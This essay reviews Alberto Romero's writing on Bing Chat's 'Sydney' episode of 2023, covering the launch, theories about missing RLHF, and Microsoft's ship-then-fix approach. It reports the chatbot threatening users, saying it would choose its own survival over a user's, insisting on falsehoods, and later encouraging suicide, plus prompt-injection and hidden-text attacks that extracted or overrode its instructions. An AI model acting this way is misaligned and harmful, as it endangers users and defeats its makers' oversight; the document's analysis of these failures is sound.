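# Alberto Romero on Bing Chat's "Sydney" behavior in early 2023

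## The launch of Bing Chat and the Sydney conversations

Bing Chat, later renamed Copilot, was a chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023. It ran on a language model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and could search the web. Within ten days, people with early access had published conversations in which the chatbot threatened them, insisted on plainly false claims and professed love to a married journalist. In some of these replies it used the name Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for the chatbot. The public soon used that name for the chatbot's hostile or emotional persona in such conversations.

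Alberto Romero wrote about the episode while it was going on. He had spent three years as a machine-learning engineer before he turned to writing, according to the podcast Data Stand-UP! (2022), and KDnuggets, a data-science site, lists him as a freelance writer and an analyst at the firm CambrianAI. He started his newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge, because his friends and family knew little or nothing about AI, and he was still publishing The Algorithmic Bridge in September 2026. Five of his texts deal with the new Bing:

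- *Google vs Microsoft (Part 1)*, from about 10 to 12 February 2023, on the launch and the product.
- *Google vs Microsoft (Part 2)*, from the week of 13 February, on Bard, the chatbot with which Google meant to answer Microsoft.
- *Google vs Microsoft (Part 3)*, from between 16 and 20 February, on the race between the two companies and on Sydney.
- *What You May Have Missed #18* (2023), a news roundup of 20 February with a short summary of the affair.
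- *Why Bing Chat Is the Most Important Failure in AI History*, of uncertain date. The roundup promised a further article on Sydney's removal, and this is probably it, which would put it after 20 February. Only the opening paragraphs are free to read; the rest is for paying subscribers.

### How companies build such a chatbot

A chatbot like Bing Chat is built on a language model, a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. At first these probabilities are useless. Developers train the program on an enormous quantity of text, repeatedly making small adjustments to its internal numbers so that the piece that actually came next gets a higher probability. To write, the program picks a piece according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and calculates again.

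A model at this stage continues whatever text it is given, whether a recipe, a court ruling or a forum argument. It has not yet been trained to answer questions or be polite, so developers tune it, usually with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several of the model's answers to the same request and mark the ones they prefer. A second program learns from these ratings to predict what score a person would give a new answer. The developers then adjust the language model until its answers get high predicted scores. ChatGPT was tuned this way by OpenAI, but people disagreed about whether Bing Chat had been too.

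Finally, the company writes a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every conversation and hidden from the user. It gives the chatbot's name, its manner and the subjects it should avoid. In a system of this kind, the model receives the instructions and the user's words as a single run of text, which it continues. A user can therefore type something that overrides the company's instructions, a trick that security researchers call prompt injection. The software also feeds the whole conversation back into the model at each turn, so after an hour or two the company's instructions are a small part of the text the model is continuing.

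Bing Chat also included Prometheus, Microsoft's name for the system that connected OpenAI's language model to Bing's search results. ChatGPT could at that time draw only on its training text and what the user typed, whereas Bing Chat could run a search, read the results and cite them in its answer. Microsoft disclosed little about how Prometheus did this, and accounts of it differed. TechPowerUp's *Microsoft to Infuse Bing with Next-Generation AI Model More Powerful Than ChatGPT* (2023) described it as a custom language model, while Romero described it as a set of techniques that sat between OpenAI's model and Microsoft's products. When a reporter for The Verge, a technology news site, asked about Bing Chat's launch, the chatbot gave answers that drew on news stories less than an hour old. Its searches could also return what users had posted about it.

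### From 7 to 17 February 2023

Microsoft presented the new Bing on Tuesday 7 February. It had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and another $10 billion a month before the launch. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly targeted Google's hold on web search. "The race starts today," he told reporters, according to Platformer's *Microsoft kickstarts the AI arms race*. Google had announced Bard the day before and gave its own presentation the day after.

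Romero described the product's several forms in the first part of his series. The ordinary search page now showed a written answer beside the links, and its search box took up to 1,000 characters. A separate chat window handled longer and vaguer requests, such as planning a trip. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, said that conventional search failed people on roughly half of their queries. The same functions also appeared in a sidebar of Microsoft's web browser, Edge. Microsoft opened only a limited preview with a waiting list, but spoke of admitting millions in the following weeks. Nadella would not tell an interviewer whether the underlying model was GPT-4, the expected successor to the models behind ChatGPT, but Microsoft confirmed in March that it was.

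The system prompt became public almost immediately. On 8 February, Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, used prompt injection to make the chatbot print its hidden instructions. They described it as the chat mode of Microsoft Bing search, addressed it as Sydney, and included a rule against disclosing that name. They also called for replies that were "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging", a phrase Romero later compared with the replies users actually got. Liu's text proved little by itself, because a language model can invent a list of rules as easily as it can repeat one. But another user, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the same instructions and posted them on Twitter on 9 February, and on 14 February a Microsoft spokeswoman, Caitlin Roulston, confirmed to The Verge that they were genuine. The company said Sydney was an old internal code name that it was phasing out.

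Early complaints about Bing Chat were mostly about ordinary hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. Microsoft's own demonstration had contained some, including errors in summaries of companies' financial reports. The chatbot's tone changed around 12 February.

A user asked when *Avatar: The Way of Water*, which had opened in December 2022, was showing. The chatbot replied that the film was not out yet, and it defended the error when the user objected. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the exchange in *Bing* (2023). At one point the chatbot correctly gave the date as 12 February 2023 but still placed the December 2022 release in the future. It then maintained that the year was 2022. *Bing Unbound*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quoted one reply as "I'm sorry, but I'm not wrong. Trust me on this one." The chatbot also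 threatened to end the conversation unless it got an apology. When the user protested that he had meant well throughout, it replied "You have not been a good user" and then "I have been a good Bing". The post went viral from a Reddit forum about Bing because the chatbot had scolded the user over its own small factual mistake.

Other users found that certain subjects made the chatbot behave the same way. One told it that it could not remember earlier conversations, which was true because each new chat began from the system prompt alone. Its replies turned gloomy and, in Romero's retelling, ended with the question "Why do I have to be Bing Search?" On 13 February a Reddit user described the chatbot's hostile response when he had it read a news article about prompt injection against Bing. Ars Technica, which had published the article, then tried the same thing and got similar results.

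On 14 February, five days after posting the rules, von Hagen asked the chatbot what it thought of him. It searched the web, found his tweets, and called him a potential threat to its "integrity and confidentiality". It told him, "My rules are more important than not harming you," and said that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably choose its own. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #1*, a long survey of the affair on his newsletter, wrote that this exchange could be said to have started it all. Bing Chat had no means of harming von Hagen, since it could only run searches and write text. Still, the threat was aimed at a real person and drew on things he had really done, which the chatbot had found by searching for his name.

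Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, tried to reproduce the published conversations by entering the same prompts, but it never seemed to work. He succeeded only when he followed up on von Hagen's tweet. Romero reported that the chatbot behaved normally in short exchanges with plain questions, and that Sydney tended to appear in long sessions or when people were looking for it. The strangest replies were shared most widely, so the screenshots are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would have seen one. They do show that several people, working separately, could elicit such replies within a week.

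By 15 February, writers were compiling examples of the chatbot's behavior. Willison published his overview that day, and the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger collected the starkest conversations in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* ("misaligned" meaning that a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend and would not want). Also that day, the chatbot told an editor at The Verge a false story about spying on one of its developers at Microsoft, falling in love with him and murdering him. On 16 February, the philosophy professor Seth Lazar posted a conversation in which the chatbot threatened to kill him. 80,000 Hours' *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk* reproduced his post and noted that even the most threatening messages ended in smiley emojis. The chatbot also accused an Associated Press reporter of a murder in the 1990s.

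Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, had the conversation that reached the widest public. He talked to the chatbot for two hours and prompted some of its replies by asking about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of a personality that a person hides. The chatbot expressed a wish to be human and a desire to be destructive. Later it said that it loved him and that he did not love his wife, and it kept returning to the subject. Roose called it "the strangest experience I've ever had with a piece of technology" in a passage that the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2023) reprinted, and said that he had trouble sleeping afterwards. He also no longer thought that factual errors were the biggest problem with such models.

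Microsoft said that very long chat sessions could "confuse" the model, which then gave answers "in a tone that we did not intend". This is a plausible explanation for Roose's conversation, since a language model tends to continue a text in the same style, and he had spent two hours talking with it about secret desires. It fits von Hagen's conversation less well, because the behavior appeared there after only a question about himself and a web search. It also doesn't explain why ChatGPT, built by Microsoft's partner OpenAI, had not behaved the same way.

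In response, Microsoft capped conversations at five exchanges and each user at 50 messages a day around 17 February. Chats about Bing Chat itself were banned, according to a summary that Romero reprinted in his roundup, and Willison described aggressive new filters that cut conversations off. A question about the chatbot's feelings could end the session. Steve Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune on 18 February that Microsoft and OpenAI were hurrying to reassure the public. Many users, however, were angry about the restrictions. They called the restricted version useless, and some said that Microsoft had lobotomized it. Romero opened his roundup with a picture captioned "Sidney is dead" (his spelling). Microsoft later gradually raised the limits to 30 exchanges per conversation and 300 conversations a day.

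## Whether tuning could have prevented Sydney

### The argument of launch week

In the first part of his series for The Algorithmic Bridge, Romero predicted that the new Bing would fail, though he had not yet used it. ChatGPT and similar models invent facts, repeat biases and can be manipulated into breaking their rules. Romero attributed these faults to how developers design and train such models, and he expected Bing to share them because Microsoft was using a stronger model of the same type.

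Romero's second step concerns Microsoft's many additions to the model. Developers can tune a model with RLHF, ground it in search results and filter its output. Romero called such additions band-aids on top of the model. "Anything you put on top can theoretically be bypassed," he wrote, and he thought users would sometimes not notice. He therefore expected Bing to fail where ChatGPT failed, though perhaps less badly.

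For false statements this is a good argument. A language model produces likely text, and a wrong figure in a sentence about earnings can be about as likely as the right one. Search results help only if the model copies them accurately. At the launch Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's work on responsible AI, conceded that users might see it "changing a small number or something". Romero thought she was playing the problem down. A few days later Willison reported that Dmitri Brereton had checked Microsoft's demonstration and found that the chatbot had given Lululemon's diluted earnings per share as $1.65, when the figure was $2.00, and had made up many of the other numbers. Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post on the first week of testing, that it planned to quadruple the grounding data for queries of this kind.

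RLHF fits Romero's account less well because it changes the model's internal numbers, which makes it part of the training he blamed for the faults. A user's message can override a hidden instruction, but tuning changes which replies the model is likely to write at all. Tuning can still fail. Users first jailbroke ChatGPT, which had RLHF, the day after its release (a jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to break its rules). But a model that sometimes fails under attack may still behave well with nearly all other users.

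Romero also argued that the same errors would do more damage in Bing than in ChatGPT. People had learned to rely on search engines, and Microsoft was selling Bing as the next generation of them, so users would believe its answers more readily. Microsoft could also reach far more people, since ChatGPT had at most about 100 million users while the largest technology companies serve more than a billion. Nobody outside Microsoft knew how Bing merged search with chat, so readers could not tell which parts of an answer came from a source and which were made up. Users could check the links, but Romero questioned the point of having a generated answer if they had to do that.

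Romero's point about reach concerned what Microsoft might achieve, since by his own figure it had about 4% of the search market. His worry about trust was more immediate. Microsoft reported that 71% of testers had given the AI-written answers a thumbs-up. That rating measures whether people liked an answer, and someone who can't tell quoted text from invented text may like a false one.

Romero's remaining objection was to how OpenAI handled jailbreaks. Its engineers patched each one after it appeared, and he thought one would eventually cause serious harm before they could patch it. He did not propose an alternative. He had already seen the leak of Bing's code name, which he thought hinted at weaknesses but was not very dangerous by itself. He contrasted it with DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a more troublesome ChatGPT jailbreak then circulating on Reddit.

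### What he had not expected

Bing produced false answers and users got past its rules, but nothing in Romero's list of typical flaws quite covers the chatbot's hostility. It scolded a man who asked for showings of *Avatar* and demanded an apology, though he had not tried to bypass anything. In the third part of his series in The Algorithmic Bridge, Romero admitted that he "wasn't expecting this." He had spent the earlier parts on the trouble with combining search and language models, while the news was now about a chatbot that threatened people.

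He added that no one knew why Sydney behaved as it did, and mentioned two guesses, one from Willison and one from Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models. Several others were circulating by then. The guesses matter to Romero's argument because they differ on whether Microsoft had tuned the model properly, and so on whether Sydney resulted from failed tuning or a lack of tuning.

### Missing, weak or failed tuning

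Willison noted that OpenAI had used RLHF on ChatGPT, which in two and a half months had produced nothing like the screenshots that came out of Bing in a few days. He had assumed Microsoft had done the same, but wrote that the existence of the leaked instructions "suggests that maybe they didn't?" He thought Microsoft had perhaps just written instructions for a new OpenAI model and released it. Romero's summary, that Sydney may differ because Microsoft "didn't apply RLHF", makes Willison's guess sound firmer than it was.

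Bing Chat's leaked instructions are weak evidence about whether it was tuned with RLHF, because a company can use both a system prompt and RLHF. ChatGPT had hidden instructions too, and Romero mentioned one that users had extracted, "Browsing: disabled". The difference in behavior between the two chatbots is better evidence.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, went further in a comment under Hubinger's post, proposing that the chatbot was "not a RLHF trained GPT-3 model at all" but a hastily prepared version of GPT-4. He thought Microsoft had tuned it to imitate sample dialogues. With this method, nobody rates the model's own replies, so a hostile one may never get a low mark. Gwern thought this tuning, combined with web searches that could drop unexpected text into the conversation, explained the behavior. He suggested that Microsoft might have used this method because OpenAI refused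 to share "the crown jewels of years of user feedback". Willison wrote in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT* that the theory matched some of his own suspicions.

Gwern had some evidence. Bird had described the training at the launch event, and as Gwern read the transcript, she mentioned only learning from examples, mainly for a separate program that blocked obvious problems such as violence. Mikhail Parakhin, who worked on Bing at Microsoft, wrote on Twitter that Sydney had developed gradually, first on an older model called Turing-Megatron and then on the best model OpenAI had produced. This fits the idea that a new model was put into an old chatbot project. But Gwern dismissed the leaked instructions as fake, although Microsoft had confirmed that they were genuine. He later weakened this claim, calling them partly unreal and incomplete.

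Hubinger considered a more worrying explanation, that failures in which a chatbot acts as if it had aims of its own, such as self-protection, may be harder to remove from larger and more capable models. If so, Microsoft could have applied everything OpenAI knew and still ended up with Sydney. Commenters cited research by the AI company Anthropic in which larger models more often expressed a wish for self-preservation. One objected that the research showed this only for models playing the part of an assistant, though Bing Chat was playing such a part. Another pointed out that the large models in the same research also tended to agree with whatever the user believed, which was not Sydney's problem.

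Hubinger treated this as one possibility among many. People discussing his post also suggested little or no RLHF, different instructions to the people rating the answers, chance differences in training, and too much optimization, where developers push a model so hard toward high scores that it behaves strangely. None of them had seen the training records, and the public conversations with Sydney were not enough to tell these causes apart.

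Arvind Narayanan, a professor at Princeton, set out four possibilities, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus annotated in an article republished by Communications of the ACM:

- Microsoft released a new model, possibly GPT-4, with no guardrails.
- Microsoft had a filter but found it too annoying for use in a search engine.
- Microsoft switched the filter off for the limited release, to get more feedback about what could go wrong.
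- Microsoft expected written instructions to be filter enough and did not foresee the results.

All four describe a choice or an oversight at Microsoft. Marcus added a fifth possibility that would help Romero's case much more. Microsoft might have taken the RLHF component trained for an earlier model and put it on the new one, where it didn't work. He compared it with DQN, a program from the AI lab DeepMind that set records on Atari games but failed after small changes, such as moving the paddle in Breakout by a few pixels. If RLHF is that fragile, each new model might need the whole process again, and good behavior in one version wouldn't guarantee good behavior in the next.

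### Long conversations and hidden rules

Microsoft's own explanation did not mention tuning. In its post on the first week, Microsoft wrote that sessions of 15 or more questions confused the model, and that the model at times reflected the tone of the questions. The company said this took "a lot of prompting" and that most people would never see it.

The *Avatar* quarrel supports the idea of reflection up to a point. When the chatbot wrote "Trust me on this one", it was repeating words from the user's previous message. But the user had been fairly mild, and the chatbot became aggressive first. Willison suggested that long sessions might also have pushed Microsoft's rules out of the context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can take into account. That cannot be the cause in von Hagen's case, because the model still had the rules in its context window. The reply that threatened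 him called the rules "confidential and permanent", a phrase from the rules themselves, and paraphrased their instructions for handling harmful requests.

Von Hagen had also supplied the terms of the threat by asking the chatbot which mattered more, protecting its rules from him or not harming him. The chatbot chose between the two. McGregor (2023) explained Roose's conversation in a similar way in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, a post on the AI Incident Database blog. The post compared language models to improv actors, who accept what a partner has just proposed and build on it. McGregor argued that every reply Roose got could be traced to the hidden rules, to earlier messages or to the patterns of human speech on the internet.

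Parts of the transcript support him. Roose asked the chatbot to imagine its shadow self and be "as unfiltered as possible", and suggested that this self might wish to see images or change its rules. The chatbot first wrote that this was "not the real me" and "just an experiment". It then listed wishes that included seeing images and changing its rules.

This is a good account of how such replies arise, without supposing that a hidden person was confessing. It does not explain why Bing was so much worse than ChatGPT, which also continues a text but did not become known for threatening people. Like Bing, ChatGPT could follow the pattern of a conversation even when that meant breaking an instruction. In one of McGregor's examples, it agreed never to use the phrase "two bits", then supplied it as soon as he typed the first half of the old "shave and a haircut" rhyme.

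Romero reported Janus's guess that Sydney was a "highly intelligent" AI in a "highly undignified" situation. Taken literally, this assumes that Sydney had feelings, which nobody had shown. A more modest version is that a model that has learned from many stories about clever machines in servitude might continue the story when its instructions cast it as a search engine. Willison similarly attributed the gloomy replies to the model having absorbed too much bad science fiction. Careful tuning might still have steered it away from that story.

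### What came out later

In March 2023, on the day OpenAI unveiled GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been using it. Yusuf Mehdi, the Microsoft vice-president who had presented the new Bing, wrote in a statement carried by GeekWire that anyone who had used the preview in the past five weeks had "already experienced an early version of this powerful model". The preview was only five weeks old, as Fortune (2023) also reported, so the February conversations had come from GPT-4. Gwern was right about the model, and Hubinger's concern about larger models at least applied to this case.

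More evidence about the tuning emerged in June, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early in the year against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without further training, as summarized in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. The warning mentioned "inaccurate or bizarre" responses, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*, but Microsoft went ahead. Gwern took the story as further proof that Microsoft had skipped RLHF. The story strongly supports that view, but the Journal's sources described a model that needed more training, which could also mean that it had received some RLHF but not enough.

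The warning also weakens Romero's claim in Part 3 that Sydney's behavior was unpredictable. OpenAI expected strange replies, though it may not have foreseen a declaration of love to a columnist. In November 2022, a user had also posted a complaint on Microsoft's support forum, with a conversation in which Sydney called the user "irrelevant and doomed". That complaint conflicts with Parakhin's account that the hostility was a genuine surprise because Sydney had run for a year in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, without a complaint of this type.

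### A lapse or a limit

If Microsoft skipped RLHF, no user bypassed it, and we can learn very little from Sydney about how well it works. A reader made a similar point in the comments on Part 3, writing that people could get Sydney-like behavior out of GPT-3, but OpenAI had tamed that model with the safeguards it created for ChatGPT. The reader was sure that OpenAI would soon add those safeguards to Bing.

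The comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT ran on an older model and could not search the web, so it could not come across a user's tweets about its own rules. Those differences may explain some of its better behavior. Still, ChatGPT had been open to the public without a waiting list since November 2022, and many people had tried hard to make it misbehave. They got it to produce forbidden content, but they did not find it quarreling with people who asked about film times.

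Romero was right that a determined user can get past the safeguards, as ChatGPT's jailbreaks had shown before Bing Chat existed. One commenter under Hubinger's post compared patching jailbreaks to the way programmers have handled a well-known class of memory errors, fixing one example after another for decades while attackers find new ones. But that doesn't mean tuning makes no difference to everybody else. On the evidence, more tuning would probably have prevented most or all of the unprovoked hostility, though it probably wouldn't have stopped people who set out to find Sydney. The episode would demonstrate the limit Romero had in mind only if tuning had failed on a new model, a possibility Marcus raised, or if the model had faults that resist tuning, a possibility Hubinger raised. The reported warning makes both less likely but doesn't rule out either.

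### Whether the repairs held

Microsoft's first repairs were mostly the kind Romero called band-aids. It shortened conversations and cut off certain subjects. It also rewrote the system prompt, telling the chatbot to end a conversation when it disagreed with the user and to refuse to discuss life, existence or sentience. None of this required changing the model. Willison expected somebody to jailbreak the chatbot again "pretty soon".

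The repairs seem to have worked for ordinary use. *Bing Unbound* reported that Microsoft soon raised the limits to six exchanges per conversation and 60 a day. By June, Microsoft allowed 30 exchanges per conversation, twice the length at which it had said the trouble occurred, so the short limit cannot have been the only thing keeping the chatbot civil. Digital Trends, whose writer had received some of the strange replies, found it in "a much better place" that month. It is unclear whether Microsoft had also retrained the model.

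People who wanted to could still make the chatbot act as Sydney. In April 2023 Cristiano Giardina put up a website called Bring Sydney Back, which contained a message in a font color that visitors could not see. When someone opened the page in Edge and started the chatbot in the sidebar, the chatbot read the message, which overrode Microsoft's instructions and brought back the persona.

In February 2024, users shared prompts that led the chatbot, by then renamed Copilot, to threaten people and encourage suicide. It also called itself SupremacyAGI and demanded worship. Many people recognized Sydney's manner, and some said Sydney had returned. Microsoft said that people had deliberately bypassed its safety filters, and that the behavior was "not something people will experience when using the service as intended".

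Microsoft's answer is a partly convincing defense of the product for ordinary users, because these replies followed prompts written to produce them. But in giving it, Microsoft also concedes Romero's point about filters, since users were still finding ways past them a year after the first repairs. One result was a reply encouraging suicide, the type of harm he feared a jailbreak might do before engineers could patch it.

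In August 2024 Microsoft removed Creative Mode, a setting through which users could still reach the model behind Sydney, but by then the persona no longer depended on Microsoft. A few days earlier, the Twitter user xlr8harder had shown that the untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B could imitate Sydney and produce a rant about Kevin Roose. Gwern had predicted in 2023 that the published conversations would end up in the training text of later models, which could then learn the character from them.

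## Romero's case against releasing first and fixing later

Microsoft fixed Bing Chat's faults after the public had found them, and Romero objected to this as much as to the faults themselves. In the third part of his series in The Algorithmic Bridge, he called this approach "ship-then-fix" and argued that competition between Microsoft and Google would make it the normal way to build AI products.

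### How a race replaces caution

Romero's argument starts with incentives. He wrote that the largest technology companies had been cautious with AI for about ten years, while smaller ones such as OpenAI and Stability AI were more active. ChatGPT's success made that caution commercially risky. Microsoft had almost no share of web search to lose and could gain by challenging Google, which had to defend its main source of revenue. Romero thought a race between the two became certain on 6 February 2023, when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced Bard. He expected business pressure to override openness and safety at both companies.

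Romero took part of the argument from François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, who predicted the "death of open research" and launches of experimental products on a huge scale. Romero linked the two. Google published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Bard, in 2017, which let outside researchers examine it and build on it. In his view, a company that keeps its research secret loses their help and has to learn from its customers. Romero called these customers guinea pigs, a comparison he credited to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind. Only small teams of testers and doubtful safeguards would protect them from a half-finished product.

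The earlier decade was less cautious than Romero made it sound. Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, recalled that Microsoft put its chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it in less than 24 hours because it was posting racist and sexist messages. More recently, Meta had taken down a chatbot trained on scientific papers after it invented a study on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Releasing first was therefore not new, but in 2023 Microsoft had a rival to beat and planned to give millions of people access within weeks.

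### Microsoft's defense

"We're going to move fast," Nadella said at the launch, and Romero added that Microsoft was also willing to "break things". In *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, the columnist Roose (2023) withdrew his praise of a week earlier, when he had called the new Bing his favorite search engine. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, defended Microsoft's approach in his reply to Roose, saying he was glad the conversation was "happening out in the open", because such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

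Romero called feedback from thousands of real users invaluable, and he agreed that a company planning to reach ten or a hundred times as many people should find problems early. A reader went further in the comments, arguing that early release lets a company try several versions on the public and withdraw the defective ones before they do harm. But Romero objected that Microsoft ignored the harm to the people it was learning from. He also doubted that these companies would know when to stop if that harm outweighed their own gains. Sooner or later, he predicted, "We'll find something we didn't want to find and it'll be unfixable."

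Scott was partly right. Von Hagen's tweets and the news articles that provoked the chatbot existed only because the product was already public. Testers could have written similar pages, but only if they had thought of it. However, paid testers can object to a wrong date, which was all it took to start the *Avatar* quarrel, and they can persist with a conversation for two hours, as Roose did. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that before the release its researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the potential harms and built tools to measure them. If so, they either tried too few conversations of this kind or did not think the results were a reason to wait.

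### What came out about the launch

On 23 February 2023, Warren reported in The Verge article *Microsoft has been secretly testing its Bing chatbot ‘Sydney’ for years* that Microsoft had planned to announce the new Bing in late February but moved the event forward by a couple of weeks to counter Bard. This supports Romero's premise that competition was setting the pace. Gwern had already guessed, in the comment that Zvi reproduced, that Microsoft was working to a hard deadline set by Google's plans.

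Still, Warren's unnamed sources spoke only about the date of an event. OpenAI had shared its new model with Microsoft the previous summer, and two more weeks would have added little to several months of testing. OpenAI's warning against rushing GPT-4 into Bing is better evidence of haste.

Another warning came on 23 November 2022, when someone in India, where Microsoft was then testing Sydney, complained on a forum under the name Deepa Gupta. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) describes how the chatbot turned rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta mentioned reporting it, the chatbot answered "You are alone and powerless", and it called a plan to share screenshots "futile and desperate". Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The support representative did not understand the complaint and asked whether it was about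 Bing.

Fortune could not confirm that Gupta's text was authentic, and Microsoft did not comment on it. But Parakhin, who had denied there were any such complaints, later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases.

Gupta's complaint weakens Scott's defense, though it fits what he said about labs. Gupta found the fault in a public trial, as Scott would have expected. Microsoft then failed to act on the report, and eleven weeks later it launched a chatbot with a similar manner to a much larger public. Releasing early to learn from users only makes sense if someone at the company reads what they write. Romero had accused Microsoft of ignoring the downsides of its method, and in this case the company also failed to learn from its users.

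It is less certain that Gupta was talking to the model behind the new Bing. In February 2023 Microsoft said the Indian trial, which began in late 2020, was based on "earlier models". Warren's sources said Sydney had far less personality until late 2022, which suggests something changed around the time of the complaint.

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times (reprinted in the NZ Herald) that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. In April 2026, after The New Yorker published an investigation, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Nobody has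 established which model answered Gupta, but GPT-4 is now a likely candidate.

In March 2025, the Wall Street Journal published an excerpt from a book by its reporter Keach Hagey that discussed who had known about the Indian test and who had approved it. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board to review powerful models before their first release, and Microsoft dates the board's procedures to 2021. Windows Central, citing the Journal's article, reported that Microsoft had run the test without the board's approval.

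Microsoft had bypassed a safety review, and OpenAI's own board of directors did not know about the test either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, failed to tell them, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the excerpt. One director heard of the test from an employee after a board meeting. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* counted the Indian deployment among the red flags that led the directors to fire Altman briefly in 2023.

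The February launch may still have been reviewed. Shaw said that a predecessor of the safety board approved Microsoft's first GPT-4-based release in early 2023. If he was right, the reviewers approved a chatbot that was threatening people within about a week of its launch.

Kokotajlo gave a more damaging account, based at least partly on what others had told him. He said the joint board learned of the Indian tests through reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and did nothing to stop the wider rollout. In the same article William Saunders, also a former OpenAI employee, complained of an attitude there of releasing things to "see what happens and fix them afterward". This is almost exactly Romero's phrase, though Saunders was talking about OpenAI rather than Microsoft.

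Romero's point about secrecy also gained support. Matsakis noted that Microsoft had not initially revealed the Indian trial or what it might have learned there. Gupta's complaint had been on a public forum for about three months when Ben Schmidt of the mapping company Nomic drew attention to it after the launch.

### What a chatbot might lead people to do

Romero thought the main danger was what users might do because of a chatbot. A program that can only search and write can still give advice, and someone who follows it may hurt themselves or others. He quoted Gary Marcus, who had written in Wired in December 2022 that the coming year might bring "our first death by chatbot". Romero also expected such a death at some point.

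He contrasted this with the alarm of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky shared a petition to "unplug the evil AI", though Romero noted in his roundup that Yudkowsky had not necessarily endorsed it. People often reply to such warnings that we can simply unplug an AI that misbehaves, and the petition called for doing that to Bing Chat, which was misbehaving.

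Romero doubted that people like Yudkowsky were very worried about Sydney in particular, and he was probably right. But he wrongly placed Yudkowsky among those who think advanced AI will be evil. Yudkowsky argues that a very capable system could kill people without malice while pursuing some other aim. For someone with that fear, Bing Chat was mostly a sign of how companies would handle later systems. Romero, however, thought the existing chatbot could already do harm.

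Romero's broader worry was what he called an AI empathy crisis, an idea he had before Bing Chat. It builds on the ELIZA effect, named after a simple 1960s chatbot, which is people's tendency to attribute understanding and feelings to a program that writes like a person. Romero expected people to pity chatbots, love them, suffer over them and believe they were sentient. He recalled Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who declared in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, and asked readers to imagine the same thing happening to millions of people. In the extreme case, he thought, movements for AI rights might clash with the need to improve human welfare.

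Ben Thompson's reaction shows how quickly such feelings can arise. In Stratechery he called his two hours with Sydney the most surprising computer experience of his life. He referred to the chatbot as "she" and wanted to know how she felt. Thompson did not think Sydney was sentient, yet for the first time he felt "a bit of empathy for Lemoine". Evidently a program could move a well-informed writer without his believing anything false about it. But Thompson came to no harm and clearly enjoyed himself. Romero's list runs from pity to campaigns for AI rights, and he does not explain at what point these responses become a crisis.

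Attachment also makes it harder to fix a product after release. Microsoft can correct a wrong earnings figure without upsetting anyone, but some users were sad when it restricted Bing Chat and they lost Sydney. Romero concluded in his roundup that if people find a new use for a product and object when the company removes that use, the company should perhaps rethink the product entirely. He admitted that the evidence was anecdotal, because few people had access and most of them probably knew a lot about AI.

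### The claim that everyone agreed

Romero made his harshest judgment in *Why Bing Chat Is the Most Important Failure in AI History*, an essay in The Algorithmic Bridge. In its free opening paragraphs, he accused Microsoft of "blatant business negligence". He wrote that the company had released Bing Chat before it was ready and then applied a superficial fix to a serious problem that was hard to solve. The timing made this worse, because public interest in AI had never been greater and the tools for assessing AI systems were falling behind.

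He also wrote that he had never seen AI ethicists, safety researchers, scientists, technology journalists and pessimists about advanced AI agree so broadly, even if their reasons differed. He names none of them in these paragraphs and gives no evidence of negligence beyond the affair itself. The missed complaints and the unapproved test in India are better evidence of it.

Critics largely agreed that the release was premature. Narayanan, the Princeton professor, called it "utterly bizarre" that Microsoft had removed the guardrails OpenAI had given ChatGPT. Zvi, who worries that AI could end humanity, was surprised that a company like Microsoft would rush out a product in this state. Matsakis found it bewildering that Microsoft had not caught some of the more obvious flaws. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that regards AI as a possible threat to human survival, judged that Microsoft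 had not tested the chatbot adequately.

They disagreed about how much it mattered. 80,000 Hours thought Bing Chat was not very dangerous. The systems it fears most have goals, make plans to reach them and seek power along the way, and it thought Bing Chat probably had no goals in that sense. It compared the launch to that of *Assassin's Creed Unity*, a 2014 video game released full of bugs. Its best guess was that companies have more reason to be careful as their systems become more dangerous, so a careless launch of a fairly harmless product is weak evidence of how they would treat a dangerous one.

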